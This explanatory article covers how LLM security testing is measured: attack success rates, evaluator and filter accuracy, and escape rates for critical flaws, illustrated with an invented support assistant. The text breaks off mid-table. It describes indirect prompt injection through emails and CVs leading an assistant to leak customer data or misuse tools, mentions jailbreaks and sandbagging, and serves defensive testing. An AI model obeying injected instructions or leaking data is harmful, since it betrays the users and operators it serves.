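# Measuring detection accuracy and critical-vulnerability escape rates in LLM security testing

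## How an AI system is tested for security flaws

Security testing of an application built on a large language model (LLM) means deliberately attacking it to find out whether someone could make it break its security rules. Practitioners often call this "red teaming", after exercises in which one side plays the enemy. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies put LLMs inside customer-service assistants, coding tools and office software, where they read private data and act on a user's behalf.

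Whoever commissions the testing usually wants to know what share of the system's weaknesses it found and what share of the worst ones it missed. Security teams report these as two percentages, a detection rate and an escape rate. Either can change substantially without any change in the system, because each depends on what the testers chose to count.

### The system and its weak points

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "large language model system" for everything a company deploys around the model, including memory stores and human operators. Four parts matter most for an attack. The model generates text. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer, sets out the application's job and its limits. Retrieved documents, such as help pages or emails, supply facts that were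 absent from the model's training. Tools are functions that the model can call to take actions, such as sending a message or changing a record.

The application joins the instructions, the documents and the user's message into one long text, which the model then continues. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this is a problem because an LLM only predicts the next token, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. A database engine, by contrast, processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart.

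Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant that reads incoming email, looks up orders and help pages, and can call tools to send replies and issue refunds. Under its written security rules, it must not show one customer's data to another or issue a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. The shop, the assistant and all their figures are invented.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make the AI system break a stated rule of this kind. Many prompts may trigger the same vulnerability.

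The best-known class of flaw is prompt injection, in which the application treats text that an attacker controls as an instruction. The attacker can type the text into the application (direct injection) or leave it in a document, web page or email that the application will later read (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV with hidden text in it. The invented support assistant is exposed in the same way because anybody can send it an email.

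A jailbreak gets a model to violate its safety policies, for instance by producing content it was trained to refuse. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate the two but allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of injection or its goal. Either convention works if a team picks one before it starts counting; otherwise, it may count the same weakness in both categories.

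Data leakage occurs whenever private information reaches someone who has no right to it. The information may be in the model's weights, retrieved documents, logs, stored memories or the system prompt, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that each needs its own remedy. A defence against leaking memorised training data, for example, does not stop a search function from fetching another customer's file. Leaks that look identical to the user may therefore be separate vulnerabilities.

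Tool misuse is the class with the most direct consequences. An attacker who can steer the model can also steer any tool it can call, so David C puts the potential damage at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. OWASP calls the underlying design fault "excessive agency", which means giving the model too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval.

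OWASP (2026) checked its latest ranking of LLM risks against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and prompt injection stayed first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare in practice.

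Real attacks often combine techniques of different classes. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft operation that used prompt injections together with code execution to take private user data. They therefore record the technique, the weakness it exploits and the resulting harm separately. A tester who logs only the technique cannot tell later whether ten successful attacks exploited ten different weaknesses or the same one.

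### One test from start to finish

A test starts as a test case, which is an attack scenario with a stated goal and a stated condition for success. For the invented assistant, the goal might be to extract another customer's home address through an email from outside. The testers add a fictitious customer to the database, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends that customer's address to the attacker in a reply.

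An attempt is one run of the test case. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to send the attack through the same route as real traffic, including filters, with the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that the company uses in production. If testers send the attack straight to the model, they measure a different system from the one customers use.

The response is whatever the system does next. If the application has tools, the response includes its tool calls as well as its text, and a harmless-looking reply can accompany a harmful call. OWASP's support-desk example ignores the wording of the reply and checks whether the system fetched a password and then used any tool that sends data outside.

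An evaluator, which may be a rule, another model or a person, then labels the attempt a success or a failure. A simple rule is enough to check whether the fictitious address left the system, but judging whether advice is dangerous may take an expert. Evaluators make mistakes, which directly affect the final figure.

The measured attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the harmful consequence occurs; storing the attack text or trying the forbidden operation is not enough. Counting attempts as successes would give an equal or higher rate from the same runs.

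The labels then go into a summary figure, most often the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts or test cases that the evaluator scores as successful attacks. Someone also has to trace each success back to the weakness that allowed it, which is easy to forget because the ASR does not require it.

### Why the same attack fails and then works

Most LLM applications choose each token partly at random from a range of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely ones are chosen. An input that the system refuses once can therefore cause a leak when it is sent again.

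*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of repeated sampling on Llama 2-7B, a small, older model. The researchers sent it 50 harmful requests in their original wording, at a common default temperature. With one response per request, their model-based evaluator found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, though an informal manual check put the share at about 42%. These figures should not be applied to current systems, but sampling more responses can reveal more successes wherever the output is random.

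If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, a single attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, and 90 attempts have about a 60% chance.

Test results can vary between runs because of randomness in the model and because the retrieved documents, tool results and preceding conversation change. OWASP warns that a system that resists an attack in a single message may still fail after ten messages, and recommends testing the two cases separately.

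### Scanners, people and search programs

A fixed scanner, which runs a stored set of attacks against the system, produces attempts with the least effort. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes garak, an open-source scanner that covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability. A scanner suits comparisons between versions of a system because the set of attacks stays the same, and newly found exploits can be added to it permanently. But developers can also patch a system against a public set of attacks, or train the model on it. NVIDIA concludes that a poor score reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score does not establish that a system is secure.

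Human red teams improvise. The practitioners whom NVIDIA and its academic partners interviewed work largely by feel, and may drop a line of attack or start a new conversation when a refusal seems near. People are also good at noticing how the parts of an application fit together. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested more than 100 products and report that simple handmade techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. But a human team's findings are hard to turn into a rate, because a different team, or the same team with another week, would have found something else. NVIDIA does not consider quantifying security the aim of red teaming, since one failure is enough to show that the failure is possible.

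Automated attack search sits between the two. A program sends an attack, scores the response, revises the attack and tries again, often with a second LLM writing the revisions. An attack revised in response to the system's defences is called adaptive. Microsoft's open-source framework PyRIT automates such strategies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it let them cover far more than manual work could and estimate how often a given failure occurs. Some search methods need access to the model's internals, which most commercial systems do not provide. A search also tends to return to whatever worked before, so it can produce hundreds of successes that are nearly identical. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) raises this concern about ASR in general, because a high rate may hide how similar the successful attacks are.

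### Why nobody has the full list

None of these methods finds every vulnerability in an application. Attackers can endlessly rephrase natural-language inputs, and new attack techniques keep appearing. Each tool or document source added to the application also gives attackers another way in. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, however small, some long enough prompt will elicit it.

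Thousands of differently worded prompts may exploit the same overly broad permission, so an endless supply of prompts does not imply endless vulnerabilities. Testers can only infer vulnerabilities from the prompts that worked, so they have no evidence of a vulnerability if nobody tried a prompt that exploits it.

This makes it hard to state what share of the vulnerabilities testing found, because calculating a share requires a total. The usual solution is to create a total artificially with a known-flaw set, a collection of vulnerabilities known to be present, which testers then try to find. In the invented example, the shop's security team prepares a test copy of the support assistant with 100 known vulnerabilities, some planted and others reproduced from past findings. Twenty are critical, meaning that they meet the programme's written rule for its highest severity level. The testers do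 not see the list.

### Four things to count

Suppose the testers now run each of 50 test cases against this copy 20 times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. The evaluator marks 120 attempts as successes. These successes come from 15 of the test cases and trace back to 4 vulnerabilities, all in the known-flaw set.

| What is counted | Result of the invented run | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 120 of 1,000 succeeded | 12% |
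| Test cases | 15 of 50 succeeded at least once | 30% |
| Vulnerabilities | 4 of 100 found | 4% |
| Systems | 1 of 1 breached | 100% |

All four rates are correct, and the first two are both called ASR. Nguyen and colleagues define ASR as the fraction of requests for which at least one response succeeds, whereas the cross-session study uses the fraction of runs that succeed. In the invented run, the 120 successes could have come from as few as 6 test cases that failed every time, or from all 50 failing two or three times each. An attempt-level ASR of 12% is therefore compatible with a test-case ASR anywhere from 12% to 100%.

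*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods used scores that measured different things. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, but the first had up to 392 responses per request in which to score a single success, while the second had one. The difference between the scores therefore does not show which method is better.

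Neither version of ASR measures how many vulnerabilities a system has. If one of the four vulnerabilities accounts for 90 of the 120 successes, repairing it lowers the attempt-level rate from 12% to 3%, assuming everything else stays the same, but three vulnerabilities remain. The system-level result, a yes or no that is useful mainly for comparing many systems, does not change.

The shop's first question is how much the testing found. The row for vulnerabilities shows 4%, which is poor, as expected from a single run of 50 test cases. To answer the second question, the team has to look up which four vulnerabilities the run found. If only one of them is critical, this run on its own has missed 19 of the 20 critical vulnerabilities, which no one could have learned from the 1,000 labels.

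## What detection accuracy can mean

Suppose the shop's security team keeps testing the copy of its support assistant and eventually finds 70 of the 100 known flaws. Its report to management gives a detection accuracy of 70%. Further down, the report credits the evaluator with a detection accuracy of 94%. It then mentions a new filter for incoming email, which the vendor sells with a detection accuracy of 91.5%. (These figures are as invented as the shop.)

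The figures for the filter and the testers are shares of different things, so they do not show that the filter does its job better than the testers do theirs.

### Flaws, responses and inputs

The 70% is the programme's detection rate, the share of a known set of vulnerabilities that testing finds. It depends on which attacks the testers tried, how long they worked and how hard the planted vulnerabilities were to find. It does not show how many of the 20 critical vulnerabilities are among the 30 that the testers missed.

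The 94% is evaluator accuracy, the share of responses for which the evaluator's decision matches the reference label. In the invented example, people read and labelled 500 responses, and the evaluator's labels matched theirs on 470. At the same error rate, about 60 of the 1,000 labels from the earlier run would be wrong. If all 60 were false alarms, half of the 120 recorded successes would not be real. Even a perfect evaluator would miss any flaw that no test case attacks.

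The filter's 91.5% is a share of inputs. A runtime filter tries to recognise attacks in outside inputs while the application is in use. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such filters, describes the common arrangement, in which the filter sits in front of the model, blocks the inputs it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest. The filter is therefore part of the system that the testers are attacking.

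When a test email gets past the filter and extracts the fictitious customer's address, the testers have therefore found a vulnerability, while the filter has missed an attack. If the shop then buys a better filter, the testers may succeed less often even though they are no worse at testing.

"Attack success rate" also has a different meaning when people apply it to a filter. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that its best filter caught 99.4% of malicious inputs and had an attack success rate of 0.6%. Both figures report the same measurement, because the paper counts an attack as successful whenever the filter fails to flag it. Shire and Kim likewise define success as getting past the filter, and they deliberately leave out what the model does next. If an email gets past the filter and the model ignores it, they count the attack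 as a success, but the shop's testers count it as a failure because no address left the system.

### The four outcomes

Evaluators and filters both make yes-or-no decisions, so both can be called detectors, and every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector flags the case | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive case** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Negative case** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

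For a filter, a positive case is an input that really contains an attack. For an evaluator, it is a response in which the attack really succeeded. The usual measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all decisions that are right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged cases that are positive |
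| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of positive cases that the detector flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of negative cases that it leaves alone |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | Average of the two rates |

The false positive rate (1 minus specificity) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are also common in papers on filters. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

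A detector can score perfectly on one measure and still miss most attacks. Shire and Kim tested a simple filter that looks for fixed keywords and patterns. On their ordinary test data, its precision was 100%, so everything it flagged was an attack, but its recall was 3.5%, so it missed nearly all the attacks. Its balanced accuracy comes to about 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

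The programme's detection rate uses only the top row of the first table. A known flaw that the testers find is a true positive, and one they miss is a false negative. Nobody can count the true negatives, because that would require listing every vulnerability the system does not have. The shop's 70% is therefore recall, and the programme's accuracy, as the formula defines it, cannot be calculated.

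Some cases may not be counted in any of the four cells. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, generally excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its calculations. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an application still has to handle an email that its filter could not process. If a filter gives no usable answer on 100 of 1,000 emails and classifies 855 of the other 900 correctly, its accuracy is 95% when unusable answers are excluded and 85.5% when they count as errors.

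### How the mix of cases changes accuracy

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. If π is the share of positive cases in the test set, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Suppose the shop's filter has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. If half the cases in a set are attacks, its accuracy is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. If only 10% are attacks, its accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%, which is the vendor's figure. The table shows the counts for 10,000 emails.

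| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 600 | 400 | 450 | 91.5% | 57.1% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 495 | 94.7% | 10.8% |

Every row describes the same filter, which misses four in ten attacks. Its accuracy rises because harmless emails, which it handles well, make up more of the set. Its precision falls for the same reason. When attacks make up 1% of the set, about nine in ten emails it flags are harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on that set, which is higher than the real filter's accuracy.

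Published test sets vary at least as much as these rows do. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tests filters for retrieved documents on two sets. One pairs each attacked document with a clean version, and the other has about nine clean documents for every attacked one, to mirror deployment. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the pooled test cases are attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would be 88.2% accurate. The paper attributes its high precision-recall scores partly to this mix and does not offer them as a universal ranking. One of its filters, Jev, ranked fairly well on those scores but missed 64.9% of the attacks at its default setting.

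Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so it does not depend on the mix of attacks and harmless emails, and the shop's filter scores 77.5% in every row. The weights stay equal however rare attacks are and however much harm each kind of error does. A shop that receives a hundred harmless emails for every attack may well not want that weighting.

Specificity also depends on which harmless cases are in the set. The best filter that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of about 0.99 on ordinary test data, where it flagged roughly 1% of the harmless inputs. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts selected from public collections because they touched on subjects such as security or instructions to a model. A filter flags an input when the input's score exceeds a threshold. No threshold let any of their three trained filters keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or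 less of these prompts.

Shire and Kim selected the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the 31% does not show how a filter would perform on normal traffic. But the shop should still expect some false alarms, because a customer who asks it to disregard an earlier email and change an order uses much the same language as an attacker.

### More vulnerabilities, lower accuracy

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a detection accuracy can mislead when it appears next to a count of vulnerabilities. The researchers built an attack search and ran it mainly against GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters.

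The search starts from seed prompts drawn from vulnerability databases and the research literature. An LLM writes candidate attacks in six categories, and the program alters them over several rounds, keeping those that score better or add variety. The categories include data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use. Others, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), don't necessarily break a security rule, so the study's "vulnerabilities" include more than the shop's.

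The detector in this study is an evaluator of the model's responses. It combines a keyword search, a comparison with reference examples of bad behaviour and a check for signs such as unusual hedging. A response counts as vulnerable in a category if the weighted score exceeds that category's threshold.

The full method found 47 vulnerabilities, 21 of them high-severity. Three human experts found 12, which gives the 3.9-fold improvement reported in the abstract. AdvPrompter, an existing automated method, found 23, so the lead over the strongest competitor is closer to twofold. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities GPT-OSS-20B has, so the "89% detection accuracy" that the abstract also reports cannot be the share of them that the method finds.

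Wei and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with different parts present. They began with pattern-matching rules and added one component at a time:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Categories covered | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 22 | 3 of 6 | 0.92 |
| + seed prompts | 28 | 4 of 6 | 0.87 |
| + attacks written by an LLM | 36 | 6 of 6 | 0.88 |
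| + semantic comparison | 42 | 6 of 6 | 0.76 |
| + repeated alteration of attacks (full method) | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.89 |

The version with the highest accuracy found the fewest vulnerabilities. This can happen because accuracy covers only the responses the evaluator receives, and those depend on the attacks. Keyword rules recognise blatant failures well, and the paper describes them as high in precision and limited in recall. If weak attacks provoke few subtle failures, the evaluator has few chances to miss one, and its accuracy can stay high.

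An evaluator can be less accurate than another and still record more successful attacks. Suppose two testing programmes each produce 1,000 responses. In the first, weak attacks succeed 100 times. The evaluator catches 30 of these successes and raises 10 false alarms, so 920 of its decisions are right and its accuracy is 92%. In the second, stronger attacks succeed 300 times. The evaluator catches 240 of these, eight times as many as in the first programme, and raises 50 false alarms, so 890 of its decisions are right and its accuracy is 89%.

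It is harder to say whether this happened in the study, because the attacks and the evaluator both change between the top and bottom rows. The results also conflict with a second ablation, in which Wei and colleagues started from the full method and removed one component at a time. Removing the repeated alteration of attacks should reproduce the row with 42 vulnerabilities at 0.76, but they report 35 at 0.88. The second ablation does include 42 at 0.76, but as the result of *removing* semantic comparison, whereas the table above lists it as the result of adding it. Wei and colleagues explain both results, once as a drawback of having the component and once as a drawback of lacking it. Until someone resolves this conflict, the study is poor evidence of how semantic comparison affects accuracy.

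A more basic difficulty is knowing which reference labels the 0.89 accuracy was measured against. Detection accuracy is not among the six metrics that Wei and colleagues define. They describe 500 annotated pairs of prompts and responses, balanced across vulnerability types and harmless examples, but they used these to set the detector's thresholds and do not say that the 0.89 comes from them. If it does, the detector was tested on the same cases used to tune it, and a real run would be unlikely to have the same mix of cases.

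Experts also audited a sample of the cases that the detector had flagged, which the authors call an estimate of the false positive rate. An audit of flagged cases estimates the share of flags that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. Calculating the false positive rate in the usual sense also requires a count of the harmless responses that the detector did not flag. The audit can't reveal successful attacks that the detector missed, because the experts saw only flagged cases. I would therefore treat the 0.89 as an evaluator score with unknown reference labels, which can't be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity.

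### Agreement with another tool

Reference labels are expensive, so evaluators may use another tool's findings instead. Snyk (2026), a security software company, did this openly in its VulnBench JS 1.0 benchmark. The benchmark tests how well LLMs find flaws in ordinary JavaScript programs rather than in AI systems, but the measurement problem is the same.

The reference list consisted of 44 findings by Snyk's own product, Snyk Code, in ten small projects. Snyk Code analyses source code without running it. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models then reviewed each project five times. The best configuration reached an F1 of 75.4% against the list. Snyk Code scored 100% because the list was its own output. Snyk warns that the score measures agreement with Snyk Code, not true detection accuracy, and that a model with lower agreement could do better against an independent reference.

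Two findings in the benchmark show how that could happen. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. They were wrong, because the code only printed the query and never ran it. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had not listed but that Snyk believes is probably real. The scoring counted both as unmatched findings, so the probably correct report lowered a model's precision just as the false one did. Repeating the runs did not help distinguish the two, since each appeared every time.

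A flaw that both tools missed does not affect the score. The scoring was also lenient in that a model got credit for naming the right type of vulnerability even if it pointed to a different file or line.

This makes it hard to say which model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting matched 68.0% of the reference list with 91.5% precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting matched 81.3% with 58.6% precision, which gave it a lower F1. Sonnet may have been the better reviewer if many of its extra reports were real flaws, but someone would have to check them. The shop would have the same problem if it compared its evaluator with a second LLM instead of with people, because a 94% match could include every mistake that the two models share.

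### Choosing the figure for the decision

A detection rate should have as its denominator whatever the decision concerns, whether flaws, responses or inputs, and it should use independently checked reference labels.

To judge whether its testing is thorough enough, the shop needs the 70% detection rate and a description of the 100 flaws. A more accurate evaluator or filter would not replace that information. To judge whether to believe a 12% attack success rate, the shop needs the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity as separate figures, because an evaluator that missed most of the few successes in the run could still have a high accuracy.

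Whether to let the filter block email automatically depends on how many attacks it catches at a false positive rate the shop can tolerate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for this measure because a filter with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1% false positive rate because a filter that screens everything sees far more harmless material than attacks. That paper chose its thresholds on the same harmless data it used for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the filters. The shop would have to set its threshold beforehand, using its own past email.

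In *From Detection to Decision*, no method caught more than 12.5% of the attacks in the pooled test set at a false positive rate of 1%. Even a 1% false positive rate would block about 99 legitimate messages in a batch of 10,000 emails that contained 100 attacks.

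## Defining the escape rate for critical vulnerabilities

The 30 known flaws that the shop's testers missed include 3 of the 20 critical ones, which is an escape rate of 15%. The live assistant gives another figure. The testers found 18 critical flaws in it before release, and 2 more surfaced within three months, so the escape rate was 2 in 20, or 10%. By the end of the first year 6 had surfaced, and the rate was 6 in 24, or 25%. (The shop's figures are still invented.)

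The same testing programme therefore has an escape rate of 10%, 15% or 25%, depending on when the rate is measured. The programme did not change between the third month and the twelfth, so the higher rate does not mean that it got worse.

### Origins in software quality work

Software companies were measuring what slips past their tests long before LLMs existed. According to Jones's *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (1996), many top companies had measured defect removal efficiency, the percentage of defects that reviews, inspections and tests eliminate, since the 1960s. PPI's *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) describes the calculation. A company records every defect it finds during development, then adds those that customers report in the first 90 days after release. If it repaired 190 defects before release and customers reported 10 more, its removal efficiency is 95%. The average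 is only about 85%, according to O'Reilly's *Post-Release Defect Removal*.

Security Practices Evaluation Framework applies the same idea to security with *Vulnerability Removal Effectiveness*, which is the number of vulnerabilities found before release divided by the number found before and after release, "at a point in time". Subtracting the result from 1 gives an escape rate. *Vulnerability Escape Rate (VER)*, a page from the security software vendor Contrast Security, defines that rate directly as the number of vulnerabilities found in production divided by the total found.

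Not everyone uses the total as the denominator. AWS's *Metrics for security testing* first compares the defects users find with those found in testing, then recommends comparing them with all defects. For the shop's first year, the first method gives 6 in 18, or 33%, and the second gives 6 in 24, or 25%. The first method gives a rate above 100% if users find more defects than the testers did.

### Four formulas

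At least four calculations can appear in a report as the share of serious problems that got through.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Field escape rate | Critical vulnerabilities first found after release / all critical vulnerabilities found by a stated date | Of the critical flaws known so far, what share came to light only after release? |
| Seeded escape rate | Critical vulnerabilities in the known-flaw set that testing missed / all critical vulnerabilities in the set | What share of a known list of critical flaws does testing miss? |
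| Security review miss rate | Reviewed code changes that introduced a vulnerability / all code changes that introduced a vulnerability | Of the changes that let vulnerabilities in, what share had the security team reviewed? |
| Filter miss rate | Critical attack cases that pass the filter / all critical attack cases sent to it | What share of the most serious attacks does the filter let through? |

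The seeded rate has a complete denominator and is available before release. But the shop has to assume that real critical flaws are about as hard to find as those in the set. Whether that is true depends on how the team planted or reproduced the flaws. With only 20 critical flaws, the 15% also has a wide margin of error.

The field rate is based on real flaws, but only those that somebody has found. Any such total grows as people find more defects, according to slides from a software quality course at RIT.

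The security review miss rate comes from *Application Security*, a page in the staff handbook of GitLab, which makes tools for software developers. GitLab's developers propose each code change as a "merge request". Staff label merge requests that turn out to have introduced a vulnerability, and other labels show whether the application security team had reviewed them. GitLab wants the rate to be as close to 0% as possible.

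This formula gives odd results at both extremes. If the team reviews nothing, its miss rate is 0%. If it reviews every change, stops 99 vulnerabilities and misses one, its miss rate is 100%, because the team had reviewed the only change that introduced a vulnerability. GitLab separately labels vulnerabilities that a review prevented, but leaves them out of this formula. The rate is hard to interpret without the share of all changes that the team reviewed. It also covers vulnerabilities of every severity, so a team that wants a rate for critical ones has to select them first.

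For the filter, a critical attack case is a test input that would exploit a critical vulnerability if it worked. If the shop sends its filter 50 such emails and 20 get through, the miss rate is 40%, or 1 minus the filter's sensitivity on those emails. This is a share of inputs, so it does not mean that 40% of the critical vulnerabilities escaped.

### The observation window

If testers found 18 critical flaws before release and n more have surfaced since, the field escape rate is n / (18 + n). This rate can only rise as more flaws surface, unless someone reclassifies a flaw. A field rate therefore means little without its observation window, the length of time over which the team counted flaws.

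Suppose the shop compares last year's version of the assistant, now twelve months old, with one released three months ago. The newer version will probably look better even if the testing was equally good, because people have had less time to find its flaws. The shop should compare both versions at the same age. A 90-day window like the one PPI describes gives an early answer, but it would have counted only 2 of the shop's 6 escaped flaws. Reporting the rate at both three and twelve months takes almost no extra work.

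The numerator and denominator also need the same end date. DevelopSense's *Defect Escape Rate* reprints an old company document for software testers to critique. The company stopped counting escapes one year after release but set no end date for its total. If the shop did this and a seventh critical flaw surfaced in month 14, its escape rate would fall from 6 in 24 (25%) to 6 in 25 (24%). If both counts ran past month 14, the rate would rise to 7 in 25 (28%).

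The company also began counting escapes when the previous version shipped, so its count appears to include some bugs that its own testers found in the new version before release.

### How many people are looking

A longer window and a larger number of users both give people more opportunity to find flaws. Krishnan criticises defect removal efficiency for ignoring both the number of customers and the time a product has been on the market. An assistant that answers 10 emails a day handles 3,650 in a year, while one that answers 10,000 a day exceeds that total on its first day.

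AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, show some sign of this effect. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, OWASP found that the number of security advisories appears to depend on adoption and community activity as well as on how autonomous the agents are.

A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, can also raise the field escape rate. If the shop had opened one on release day and participants had found all 6 flaws within three months, the three-month rate would have been 25% instead of 10%. The assistant would have had the same flaws either way, but with the bounty the shop could have repaired them sooner. A manager whose bonus depends on a low field escape rate therefore has a reason not to run a bounty.

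A field rate of 0% can mean that testing found every critical flaw. It can also mean that the product has few users, that nobody with the right skills has examined it, or that attackers have found flaws, which they have no reason to report.

Some attacks are also hard for the victim to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that could expose a user's email. The data left from the provider's servers, so a company that relied on logs from the user's browser or its own computers could have recorded no incidents even during an attack.

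A shop that reports 0% should therefore also report how many people used the assistant, for how long, and whether anyone was trying to break it. If testers and users have both found nothing, the formula gives 0 / 0, so the rate is undefined.

### Who decides what is critical

Many security teams take their severity levels from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, a rater assesses a flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether a user has to do anything, and how much confidential information it exposes. A formula turns these ratings into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 or above are critical.

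Raters often disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four vulnerabilities each. The study used five vulnerabilities to examine the Scope metric, which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. Raters split about 60 to 40 on Scope for all five.

The same people were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them re-rated two of the vulnerabilities, and 68% gave at least one a different severity level. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed level. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, but raters who consulted the official documentation did better. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to "low".

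Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities and metrics that experts found difficult, and they did not study AI systems, so the shop's own ratings may not change at the same 43% rate. Many changes would also not move a flaw between high and critical. But with only 20 critical flaws in the set, a few reclassifications would noticeably change the escape rate.

Microsoft presented a separate severity table for AI systems in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Under this table, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the same flaw is only "important". If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft assesses the problem separately as a content issue. Extracting the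 system prompt is out of scope.

Under these rules, an email that makes the shop's assistant send out another customer's address is critical if it works without anyone's help. The table does not clearly cover a customer who persuades the assistant to grant an undeserved refund on their own order, because this involves no other user's data or authority. If the shop considers large refunds critical, it has to write its own rule for them.

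Microsoft's severity labels do not always match CVSS either. STAR Labs' *Azure*, a list of flaws in Microsoft's cloud products, includes an Azure Bot Service flaw with a severity of "critical" but a CVSS score of 7.7, which is in the CVSS "high" range. A team that counts critical flaws has to state whether it uses the label or the score.

OWASP is developing a scoring system specifically for AI agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 2026. It starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The rater scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors, including its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory across sessions. OWASP then calculates

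AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M.

B is the CVSS base score, which must come from version 4.0, and F is the sum of the ten factors. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. M is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. As in CVSS, a score of 9.0 or above is critical.

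Suppose a flaw in the shop's assistant has a base score of 8.0, the ten factors add up to 5, a demonstration exists and defences are weak. The result is 8 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.97, which rounds to 9.0, so the flaw is rated critical. If the rater scores one factor 0.5 lower, the result is 8.87, which rounds to 8.9, and the flaw is rated high instead.

The choice of M matters even more. The part of the formula in brackets cannot exceed 10, so a flaw with partial defences can score at most 8.3. An organisation that claimed partial defences for every flaw would have no critical vulnerabilities, and therefore no escape rate. OWASP tries to prevent this by setting M to 1 unless the assessor can demonstrate that the defences work. It also describes the value 0.67 as provisional.

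### Moving two borderline flaws

The table shows what happens to the shop's seeded escape rate if a rater changes the severity of just two flaws.

| Change in severity | Missed | Total critical | Seeded escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 20 | 15.0% |
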